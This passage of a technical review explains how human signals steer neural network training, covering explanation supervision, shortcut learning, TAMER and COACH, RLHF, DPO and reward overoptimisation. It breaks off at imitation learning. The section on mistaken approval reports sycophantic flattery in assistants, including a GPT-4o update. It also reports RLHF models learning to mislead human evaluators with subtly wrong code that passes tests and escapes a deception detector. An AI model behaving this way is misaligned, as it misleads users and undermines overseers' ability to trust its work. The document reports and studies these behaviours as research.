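# Steering the training of deep networks with human knowledge: feedback, corrected explanations, supervised attention, and their limits

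## What it means to steer a network's training with human knowledge

A deep neural network is a program that learns a task from examples, such as photographs labeled with the object they show or chest X-rays labeled with a diagnosis. In ordinary training, people contribute only these labels, though they usually know more. A radiologist, for example, knows which part of an X-ray shows the disease and that the lettering in the corner is irrelevant. Steering a network's training with human knowledge means getting some of this extra knowledge into the network. People can rate its outputs, take over when it makes a mistake, mark the parts of an input it should have used, or point out that a right answer was based on the wrong evidence. Anything they supply beyond the ordinary labels is a *human signal*.

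### How a signal reaches the weights

A network's *weights* are the numbers, often millions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these weights. For each labelled example, the network produces a probability for every possible answer, and a formula called the *loss* measures the mismatch with the label as a single number. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct answer. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

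A procedure called backpropagation then calculates how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. *Gradient descent* moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats with the next examples. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained an image classifier this way on 1.3 million photographs, 128 at a time. They went through the whole collection 70 times, which took about 12 days on one graphics card.

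*Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained network, usually on less data and for a narrower purpose. It can leave some weights unchanged. In *Embedding Human Knowledge into Deep Neural Network via Attention Map*, Mitsuhara, Fukui and colleagues (2019) froze the layers that extract image features and updated only the branches after them. Human signals often enter during fine-tuning because people need to see a working network's outputs or mistakes before they can comment on them.

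Many of the methods for using such signals share one form. They add a second term to the loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \, L_{\text{human}}$$

The task loss is the ordinary one, computed from the labels. The human-signal loss grows as the network departs from what the person supplied, and could be, for example, the distance between the network's map and one a person drew. Because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, every training step is a compromise between the two losses, and λ sets how much the person's signal counts. The signal has no effect at λ = 0, but at a very large λ the network will match it even where that ruins its answers. An unannotated example adds nothing to the second term, so people can annotate only a fraction of the data. *Going Beyond XAI* (Gao, Gu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of methods that supervise a model's explanations,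 gives the general objective in this form, with a third term for properties that any good explanation should have, such as sparsity.

The value of λ is hard to interpret as a measure of trust in the person, because it also compensates for a difference in scale between two terms. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, recommend a value that gives the two terms similar orders of magnitude, which was 1,000 in most of their experiments. In the work of Mitsuhara's group, by contrast, the map term was typically larger than the classification terms, and they used the factor to adjust for this.

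A weighted penalty is also preferable to a hard rule because people mark things carelessly. Gao and colleagues point out that a coarsely drawn outline can miss parts of an object that matter to the prediction, and that a network forced to follow it exactly would lose them. With a penalty, the network can still learn from the labels to use those parts.

Some methods don't use a second term. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, an overview by Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), describes systems that turn a person's correction into new training examples, others that impose it as a hard constraint, and others that leave the model unchanged and adjust its output.

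### Shortcuts, and why test accuracy misses them

Labels specify the right answers but not how a network should reach them. A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the intended task. A well-documented medical case comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient network in Indiana. The researchers trained a network on radiographs from the first two and measured its performance by *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen radiograph with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect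 ranking. The network reached an AUC of 0.931 on new radiographs from the same two institutions, but only 0.815 on those from Indiana.

The explanation was that pneumonia rates differed greatly between the hospitals: 34.2 per cent of Mount Sinai's films carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2 per cent of the NIH's. Ranking the pooled test films by hospital alone would give an AUC of 0.861. The researchers trained a second network to identify the hospital, and it was right on all but 12 of 22,062 NIH test films. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view. Knowing the hospital doesn't help rank films from the same hospital, and the pneumonia network's AUC fell to 0.805 on Mount Sinai's films alone and 0.733 on the NIH's.

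Hospitals differ in many ways, so that pattern is only suggestive, and Zech and colleagues also ran a controlled version. They drew training groups of equal size that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. When the pneumonia rate was 5 per cent at both, the network scored 0.739 on new films from the same hospitals and 0.732 on films from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at the NIH, the score rose to 0.899 on films from the same hospitals and fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana. The Indiana collection held only 39 pneumonia cases, so its scores are imprecise, but the gap for the uneven group is far too wide to be due to chance.

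Every one of these networks would have passed the standard check, in which researchers split their data at random, train on one part and test on the other. A random split leaves the shortcut in both parts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows the problem with a toy task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. At least three rules fit such data: the shape of the object, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and the position. All three work equally well on test pictures of the same kind. They give different results only under *distribution shift*, a difference between training and test data. When the researchers broke the link between object and position, their simple network dropped to random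 guessing because it had learned position.

The network could not have learned from the training pictures that people meant shape. This is the main argument for human signals beyond labels, since people have the missing information and collecting more data of the same kind does not supply it. The pneumonia case also shows how hard that information can be to convey. A person can easily point to the metal token, but a network that had learned to ignore it would still have had the shortcut available. When the researchers divided NIH films into 49 regions, an average of nearly 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty.

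### Attention maps and attribution maps

If a person marks the lungs as the place to look, training has to compare that mark with something taken from the network. Two different things can be used for this comparison, and papers often describe both in the same words.

An *attention map* is a set of weights inside the network that scales parts of the input or features during prediction. Fukui, Hirakawa and colleagues (2018), in *Attention Branch Network*, built an image classifier with a side branch that produces such a map. The classifier uses the map to weight its features, and people can view it to see where the network is focusing. Because the map is part of the calculation, editing it by hand can immediately change the prediction.

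An *attribution map*, or saliency map, scores how much each part of the input mattered to a trained network's prediction. Researchers compute the map from the network, so editing the map does not change the network. To get a different map for the same image, they have to change the network's weights.

Attention weights and attribution methods can disagree about the same prediction. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) argue that attention weights describe only one point in the computation, where the features may already include information from elsewhere in the input, whereas attribution methods typically follow the whole path from input to output. They also review studies in which a text classifier made the same prediction with quite different attention weights. They see no good reason for a developer to prefer attention for finding out which inputs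 mattered. Their argument is limited to language models and this purpose, and it does not count against intervening on attention maps. It does mean that a network whose attention map covers the lungs may still be using the corner of the film. Gao and colleagues, like many others, use "rationale", "attention" and "saliency map" interchangeably, so readers have to check which kind of map a given experiment trained.

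Three attribution methods come up repeatedly.

For image networks, *input gradients* go back to *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013). One backward pass gives the derivative of a class score with respect to each pixel, and the size of the derivative shows how strongly a small change in that pixel would move the score. The method measures sensitivity, which is slightly different from importance. When a network's confidence in its answer is high, the gradients can be near zero even at the pixels that determined that answer.

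Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced *Grad-CAM*, which works on the feature maps of a late layer. Each map records where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each map to get that map's weight, adds up the weighted maps, and keeps only the positive values. The result is specific to a class but coarse, a 14 by 14 grid in two of the networks they used.

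*Occlusion* covers part of the input and records how the output changes. When Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over a photograph of a dog with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply once the square covered the dog's face, and the network's top prediction became "tennis ball". However, a partly covered picture may be unlike anything in the training data, so some of the drop can come from the input being unusual.

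Input gradients and Grad-CAM take little compute and are differentiable functions of the weights, so they are suitable for the human-signal term of the loss. Occlusion requires a separate run of the network for each position of the occluding square. Researchers also use it to check maps from other methods.

Researchers often score how well a map matches a region that a person marked by using *intersection over union*, the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together. Two regions of 100 pixels each that overlap in 50 pixels cover 150 and score one third. The score ranges from 0 for regions that don't overlap to 1 for identical regions. Turning a map of continuous values into a region requires a threshold, and the score depends on which threshold is chosen. Selvaraju and colleagues used 15 per cent of the maximum when they drew boxes around objects. A high score shows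 that a map has *plausibility*, meaning that it looks right to people, but doesn't establish its *faithfulness*, which is whether it reflects what the output depends on.

### People in the loop before deep learning

Computer vision systems used human input well before deep networks became dominant, mostly for distinctions that are hard for both machines and laypeople, such as those between closely related bird species. *Visual Recognition with Humans in the Loop* (2010) treated recognition as a game of twenty questions covering 200 species. The system combined an ordinary vision algorithm with a user's answers, allowed for mistakes in both, and tried to identify the species in as few questions as possible. The answers raised accuracy, and the vision algorithm reduced the number of questions needed. *Multiclass Recognition and Part Localization with Humans in the Loop* added a second kind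 of input, clicks on the parts of the object. The system chose whichever question would be most informative, and the researchers measured the user's effort in seconds.

In these two systems the person's main job was to help identify the bird at hand. Deng, Krause and Fei-Fei (2013), in *Fine-Grained Crowdsourcing for Fine-Grained Recognition*, instead collected knowledge that a model could keep. Their online game, "Bubbles", showed players a heavily blurred picture and asked which of two categories it belonged to. Players could uncover circular patches in full detail, but each patch carried a penalty, so they had reason to uncover only those that helped distinguish the categories. After 90,000 games on 800 confusing pairs of classes, Deng and colleagues had a collection of patches that people had found decisive, which their algorithm used as features. It scored 58.47 on a set of bird images,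 compared with 43.72 without the crowd's contribution. Other researchers later used the same patches to make attention maps.

In parallel work on language, annotators marked a *rationale*, the part of a text that justified its label, and researchers used these marks to help train a simpler kind of classifier. People could also adjust some models directly. Teso and colleagues describe EluciDebug, a program that sorted email with a naive Bayes classifier, which keeps a separate weight for each word. The program showed users which words had counted towards "work" or "personal" and by how much, and users could raise or lower each word's weight.

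A deep network has no such dial. The one that Zech's group used for pneumonia, small by today's standards, had 6,963,081 parameters, and no single one of them stands for "metal token in the corner". Mitsuhara and colleagues give this as the reason earlier ways of building in human knowledge, which relied on decision trees and other models with few parameters, rarely carried over to deep learning. In newer methods, a person comments on something visible, such as an output or a map, and gradient descent adjusts the millions of weights to fit the comment.

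### Five channels

To illustrate the kinds of comment a person can make, suppose the pneumonia network also drafts a short report on each film for a radiologist to review.

A person can judge a network's outputs, for instance by picking the better of two drafts. In the best-known version, a second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict such judgements, and its scores are then used to train the first. She can also correct the output herself, by rewriting a draft or changing a diagnosis, and the network then learns to imitate her version. Both are *feedback* on what the network did, and neither directly addresses why it did it.

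The other channels let a radiologist tell the network which evidence to use or ignore. In *attention supervision*, she outlines the lungs, or an eye tracker records where she looks as she reads the film, and training pushes the network's map towards those regions. In *explanation correction*, she sees an attribution map that highlights the metal token and marks this as the wrong evidence, and the loss then penalises the network for depending on it. The last channel uses *concepts*. She may object to the network using any trace of which hospital took the film, but such traces run through most of the image, so she has no region to mark. Training then needs internal features that correspond to ideas people can name.

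## Learning from people's judgements of a model's outputs

People can often judge a performance they could not give themselves. Someone who has never flown a helicopter can see whether a landing was smooth, and a reader can pick the better of two summaries without writing either. In the first methods to use this ability, a person watched a program act and pressed one key for good and another for bad. In later methods, a person picks the better of two outputs, and developers now commonly train language models this way.

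These methods belong to *reinforcement learning*, in which a program, the *agent*, tries actions and learns from a numerical *reward*. It learns a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Normally a programmer writes the formula for the reward, which is easy for a game with a score but hard for the quality of a summary. People's judgements can replace the formula.

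### A trainer's good and bad signals

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). An ordinary reinforcement learner has to work out which of many past actions earned a reward, because the reward can come long after the action. Knox and Stone argued that an attentive trainer already takes this delay into account, since she presses "good" when she sees a move that will lead to reward later. Her signal labels what the agent has just done, so the agent can learn to predict it with ordinary supervised learning. A TAMER agent fits a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts her signal for action a in situation s, and takes the action with the highest prediction. When she presses nothing, the agent leaves Ĥ unchanged, because she may have stopped watching.

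People's reaction time makes it harder to tell which action their feedback is about. Knox and Stone assumed that people need at least 0.2 seconds to react, and by then a fast-moving agent may have taken one or more further actions. They therefore chose a probability distribution for the delay and used it to divide the credit for each piece of feedback among the recent actions.

Nine people trained agents to play Tetris this way, and by the third game the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. An earlier learner that also predicted a value for each move cleared about 5 at that stage and peaked at 50 after 120 games. Other programs did far better without a trainer, given enough practice. A genetic algorithm, for example, reached 586,103 lines after 3,000 games. Human feedback made learning faster, but the improvement ended early. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth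 game because they didn't think they could make the agent any better.

TAMER's model was linear, and it worked on features that the researchers had chosen. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced it with a deep network that took in the screen of the Atari game Bowling. One person cannot supply enough signals to train such a network from nothing, so they reduced what the signals had to teach. Before any person took part, they trained an encoder to compress two screens, 51,200 pixel values in all, into 100 numbers from which a second network could reconstruct the picture. They then froze the encoder and trained only a small network on top of it. They also stored every signal and used it repeatedly, with an update from the store every 10 time steps, while a new signal arrived about every 25. For a signal h, the loss on each recent action was

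$$w\,\bigl(\hat{H}(s,a) - h\bigr)^2$$

where the weight w is the assumed probability that the trainer meant that action.

Nine trainers had 15 minutes each, enough to give roughly 1,000 signals. On average, the agents passed the trainers' own scores after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's after 15, and six of the nine trainers ended up with an agent that played better than they did. The original TAMER and two standard deep reinforcement learners learned nothing useful in the same time. However, the test used only one game, and ordinary deep reinforcement learning was known to do badly at it. Trainers tended to wait until the pins fell, two to four seconds after the throw, before giving feedback, and assuming a delay distribution that favoured quicker reactions gave worse results.

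TAMER works best if trainers always give the same signal for the same action in the same situation. Knox and Stone already suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this online by asking people to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing certain squares. The researchers scripted the dog to behave badly, passably or well in the first two rounds, depending on the participant's group, and to take the same passable walk for everyone in the third. On a scale from −50 to 50, the first step of that walk received an average of 9.8 from people who had watched the bad dog, −18.3 from those who had watched the passable one, and −10.8 from those who had watched the good one.

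People were evidently commenting on whether the dog was doing better or worse than usual. Reinforcement learning has a name for this quantity, the *advantage*:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here Q is the expected total future reward if the agent takes action a now and then follows its policy π, and V is the expected total if it follows π throughout. Suppose three actions have Q-values of 1, 2 and 3. If the agent nearly always picks the worst action, V is about 1, so the middle action has an advantage of about +1 and deserves praise. Once the agent reliably picks the best action, V is about 3 and the middle action's advantage is about −1. The best action's advantage has also shrunk to about zero, which fits earlier reports that trainers give less feedback as an agent learns.

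MacGlashan's group built an algorithm on this, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which puts the trainer's signal where a standard update has the advantage. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends it to deep networks. With a signal f of −1, 0 or 1, each update moves the weights θ along

$$f \,\nabla_{\theta} \log \pi_{\theta}(a \mid s)$$

so "good" makes the action more probable, "bad" makes it less probable, and silence changes nothing.

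An experiment with a small wheeled robot showed why it matters how an algorithm interprets feedback. Using TAMER, the researchers gave the robot many rapid rewards to train it to stay still when a ball was in view, and they also trained it to move forward when a cylinder was in view. With both objects in view, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once for this, and it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the signal TAMER had predicted for staying, so the update lowered that prediction below the one for moving. Under COACH, any praise strengthens the behaviour. The robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each with COACH, and three of the five with TAMER. However, the comparison was informal, and one of the researchers was the trainer.

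COACH also provably converges to a local optimum if the trainer's signals equal the advantage. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves convergence for a later variant under the same condition. Real trainers can meet this condition only roughly, because they have to guess the agent's policy from its behaviour.

### Comparing two behaviours

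Both TAMER and COACH need a person to watch the agent while it learns. This is practical for 15 minutes of bowling but not for tasks that take an agent thousands of hours. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people judge less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment. They trained a reward model to predict these judgements, then used the predicted rewards to train the agent for as long as needed.

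They also changed the question. Instead of scoring behaviour as it happened, a person watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and said which was better, that they were equally good, or that she couldn't compare them. In some tasks people found this easier than giving a score. To turn such answers into a reward, Christiano's group used the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula from 1952 that resembles the rating system for chess players. If the reward model gives two clips total rewards of R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

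$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

If a reward model gives two clips rewards of 1.2 and 0.4, the gap is 0.8, and the formula puts the probability that the person chooses the first clip at 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or 69 per cent. Training uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss. If the person chose the first clip, the loss is −ln 0.69, about 0.37, and gradient descent widens the gap a little. If she chose the second, the loss is −ln 0.31, about 1.17, and the gap shrinks. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding 10 to every reward changes none of them, and the zero point of a reward model's scale is arbitrary.

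The formula does not model mistakes separately, so disagreement between annotators makes two clips seem close in quality. Suppose one clip is plainly better but annotators pick the wrong one at random in 25 per cent of comparisons. The reward model fits these answers best when it predicts a 75 per cent chance of the better clip being chosen, which corresponds to a gap of ln(0.75/0.25), about 1.1. The learned gap stays near that figure however large the real difference is. Christiano's group allowed for mistakes by assuming that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which makes 5 per cent of answers wrong even for the clearest pairs. The learned gap can then grow because the formula already accounts for these mistakes.

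The agent practised and produced new clips while people compared some of them and the reward model trained on all the comparisons so far. To choose pairs, the researchers trained several reward models on different samples of the data and sent people the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. This disagreement only roughly indicated which comparisons would be useful, and in some tasks choosing pairs this way made the results worse.

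The experiments needed little human work. For the simulated robots, human raters made 700 comparisons per task. Contractors averaged three to five seconds per comparison, so 700 took between 35 minutes and an hour. Across all the experiments with real people, including the Atari games, each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The contractors saw only a one- or two-sentence description of each task, but their comparisons were enough for the agents to learn most of the tasks without access to the true reward. The researchers also used about an hour of feedback to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task with no obvious reward formula.

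### The three-stage recipe for language models

A text version of this method became the standard way to turn a language model, which continues text, into an assistant that answers requests. It is usually called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. OpenAI used it to train a model to summarize text in 2020 and to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes its three stages.

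Developers first fine-tune the language model on demonstrations, which are example requests with good answers, until it produces answers worth comparing. They then sample two answers to each of many requests and ask people which they prefer. They use these choices to train a reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable. The update has the same form as COACH's, except that an advantage calculated from the reward model's scores replaces the trainer's key press.

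The last stage does not maximise the score alone. For a request s and an answer a, the quantity to maximise is, on average,

$$R(s,a) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid s)\bigr)$$

where π is the model in training and π₀ the model at the end of the first stage. D_KL, the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, measures how far the two have drifted apart. To compute it, one takes answers from the new model, finds how many times more probable each has become, and averages the logarithms. It is zero for identical models. An answer that has become 20 times more probable contributes ln 20, about 3. The factor β sets the price of drifting. The penalty is there because the reward model has only learned to judge answers like those of π₀.

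The exact solution to this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(R/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose two answers start out equally probable and β is 0.5. If 25 per cent of comparisons are wrong, the learned gap in R can reach at most 1.1, which makes the better answer nine times as probable as the worse. If only 5 per cent are wrong, the gap can reach 2.9 and the ratio about 360. Most comparisons are correct in both cases, but a model trained on the noisier comparisons gives the worse answer far more often.

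### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF keeps several large networks running at once and is sensitive to its settings. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues published a shortcut, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, give the derivation in its current form. It starts from the exact solution above, rearranged to give the reward:

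$$R(x,a) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)} + c(x)$$

The term c(x) depends only on the request x. The Bradley-Terry formula compares two answers to the same request, so c(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that contains only the language model's own probabilities for the preferred answer a⁺ and the rejected answer a⁻:

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(a^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(a^+ \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(a^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(a^- \mid x)}\right)$$

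where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). In effect, an answer's reward is how much more probable the model has become to write it. With β at 0.1, the 69 per cent prediction from the earlier example requires the odds between the two answers to shift by a factor of e⁸, almost 3,000. That sounds drastic, but if the whole shift came from a preferred answer 100 words long, each word would only need to become about 8 per cent more probable. The loss depends on the difference alone, so it can also fall while both answers become less probable, provided the rejected one falls further.

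Neither DPO nor reinforcement learning was consistently better in tests by Ackermann and colleagues. They had models summarise online posts and counted how often a large reward model scored the result higher than a reference summary. For a model with 1 billion parameters, this happened 43.7 per cent of the time with DPO and 62.9 per cent with reinforcement learning. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model from the same family, the figures were 64.8 and 47.3 per cent. These were small models, and the larger one had only a single training run per method. DPO did better when comparisons were scarce.

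### Reward overoptimisation

A reward model learns from a limited sample of judgements, so as a language model trains further against it, the language model's answers may increasingly score well for reasons that people would reject. This is called *reward overoptimisation* when the score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers stalls or falls.

Measuring this with people would take an enormous number of judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a *simulated user*, a program that stands in for the person. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, defined what counted as good and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those labels. As they optimised a language model against each proxy, the gold score rose at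 first and then fell.

They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by *best-of-n* sampling, in which the model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With d as the square root of the divergence from the starting model, simple curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

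In these curves, β is a fitted constant unrelated to the drift penalty. Roughly, α describes the early gains and β describes how quickly overoptimisation reduces them. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and all the improvement is gone at twice that distance. The researchers chose this curve using data with n up to 1,000, then tested it with n up to 60,000, where it still predicted the scores well.

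Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results, but proxies of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many comparisons clearly helped, while training four times on the same ones gave no benefit. A larger language model gained less from the process because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

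Random error alone cannot explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy score were the gold score plus random error, choosing the highest-scoring answers would partly mean choosing answers whose scores the error had raised. Gao, Schulman and Hilton worked out this case and found that half of any apparent gain is real when the gold scores and errors are normally distributed with equal variance. Errors of this kind could slow the rise in the gold score but never reverse it.

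Ackermann and colleagues attribute it to distribution shift. The reward model learns from the starting model's answers, but then has to score answers from a model that training has changed. They show that collecting more comparisons of the old answers doesn't fix this. A reward model can never match human judgement everywhere, and the one that best fits the old answers is generally not the best fit for the new ones.

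DPO is also prone to overoptimization, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to human-written ones, and found that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fitted the results for DPO and related methods. Longer answers are known to win comparisons without being better, but correcting for length did not remove the effect and may have made it worse.

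The drift penalty is the standard defence. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that it raised the language model's proxy score at a given distance from the start, but not its gold score. The penalty's effect was much like stopping the training early, though they warned that this finding could depend heavily on their settings. In 2025, Ackermann and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty and found that a well-chosen value did improve the gold score, though by less than their own method.

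Another defence is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. Coste and colleagues, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2024), used the models' lowest score for each answer, or subtracted a penalty for disagreement, and greatly reduced overoptimization in simulations like those of 2022. However, Eisenstein and colleagues, in *Helping or Herding?* (2024), found that reward models trained on the same comparisons tend to share mistakes, and an answer that exploits a shared mistake causes no disagreement.

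Fresh feedback addresses the distribution shift because people judge the answers the model gives now. Christiano's group found in 2017 that collecting comparisons throughout training kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. Kim and colleagues calculated how many comparisons are needed to reach an error of ε. The number grows as 1/ε² if all comparisons come from the starting model, but only as ln(1/ε) if each round comes from the latest model, because each improvement makes the next round more informative. For an error of 0.01, these expressions give 10,000 and 4.6, each multiplied by the same measure of how poorly the starting model covers the answers it should end up giving. The proof assumes a simplified kind of model, large enough rounds, and judges who follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. In their experiments with real language models, the version with fresh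 comparisons also did better and improved steadily from round to round. However, judges have to be available throughout training, which is one reason developers often replace people with AI judges.

Ackermann and colleagues tried to get some of the benefit of fresh feedback without new labels. Their *off-policy correction* retrains the reward model on the old comparisons but gives more weight to pairs of answers that the language model has become more likely to write. If each answer in a pair has become three times as likely, that pair counts nine times as much. On the summaries, the win rate of the 1-billion-parameter model rose from 62.9 to 73.6 per cent. For chatbot answers, the gains were three or four percentage points.

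The evidence that the reweighting itself caused these gains is weaker than the win rates suggest. Full weights vary so wildly that the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into about 1.01. They also changed the drift penalty to measure distance from the latest version of the model instead of the original. In a separate comparison with one run per method, ordinary reinforcement learning won 59.6 per cent of comparisons, the changed penalty alone 67.5 per cent, and the complete method 71.7 per cent. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came without any correction to the reward model. Another model judged the outputs in all these tests.

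*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a law that relates the achievable reward to the number of comparisons and the permitted drift. The law accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in experiments that used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. If it also holds for human annotators, developers could estimate how far to optimise with the comparisons they have, or how many more they would need to go further.

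### When people approve of the wrong answer

The gold-model experiments treat the judge as right by definition, so they can show a language model exploiting an imperfect copy of someone's judgement but not what happens when the judgement itself is mistaken. A reward model that perfectly predicted people's judgements would still reward outputs that persuade or please people, even when those judgements are mistaken.

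The best-known result is *sycophancy*, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), found it in five AI assistants. They also found that, in the human comparisons used for training, agreement with the user's stated views was among the best predictors of which answer a person preferred. People sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. A reward model trained on such choices learns to reward agreement, because doing so helps it predict its annotators' preferences correctly.

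OpenAI encountered the problem in ChatGPT when it updated GPT-4o, then the product's main model, on 25 April 2025. It began to withdraw the update three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, published that May, the company explained that the update had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and noted that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

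The checks before release hadn't stopped the update. The model scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users who received it in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and gave more weight to the favourable results. Because the trial measured whether users were pleased, it favoured a model that had learned to please them. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs data, so only the company's own estimate indicates how much that data contributed. The company promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when evaluation and trial results are good.

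*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Wen and colleagues, concerns errors that people fail to see, whereas flattery is fairly easy to recognise. The researchers gave people limited time to judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF, and compared their verdicts with the known correct answers. The tasks were programming and answering questions about long passages. People approved of the answers more often after RLHF, but the answers were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading questions and 18.3 for the programs.

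On the programming task, the trained model wrote partly incorrect programs that still passed every test the evaluators devised. The programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors people usually look for. Because earlier work had relied on rewards designed to be exploited, Wen and colleagues used ordinary training practices and did not set out to produce a deceptive model. They also found that a method for detecting models deliberately trained to mislead did not reliably detect this unintended deception.

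Most defences against overoptimisation help little when annotators make consistent mistakes. Several reward models will all score an answer highly if the annotators consistently like it. New comparisons from the same people, under the same time pressure, will add more of the same mistakes. The drift penalty can limit the damage, but only by also limiting everything else the model learns from feedback.

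When a model gives a bad answer, it can help to find the comparisons that led to it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, start from an unsatisfactory answer and search the training data for a small set of comparisons that, combined, account for its high reward. They adjust the reward model to undo what it learned from those comparisons, then retrain the language model on the affected requests while keeping its other answers close to what they were. They report that this improves models already trained with RLHF. Someone, or some program, must first recognise the bad answer, so the method would miss errors that neither detects. In their experiments, publicly available reward models identified bad answers using a threshold that people had set.

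Casper and colleagues had warned of this in a 2023 survey, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They separated problems that better practice could solve within RLHF, such as careless or badly chosen annotators, from those that require methods beyond it. The second group included people's inability to judge difficult work well and a model's ability to learn to mislead them.

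## Learning from corrected actions, edits and written comments

Rewriting a summary or commenting on what is missing gives a model more information than marking the summary as worse than another, because it shows what a better one would contain. With a robot, a person can take over the controls and demonstrate the right movement. The methods for using such corrections grew out of *imitation learning*, in which a network learns to copy an expert's actions.

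### Why demonstrations are not enough

The simplest form of imitation is *behaviour cloning*, which is ordinary supervised learning. For example, an expert drives round a track, and a network learns to predict her steering from the camera image. Once the network drives, its own steering determines which images come next. A small mistake can take the car to a part of the road the expert never visited. The network has had no training there, so it is likely to make another mistake.

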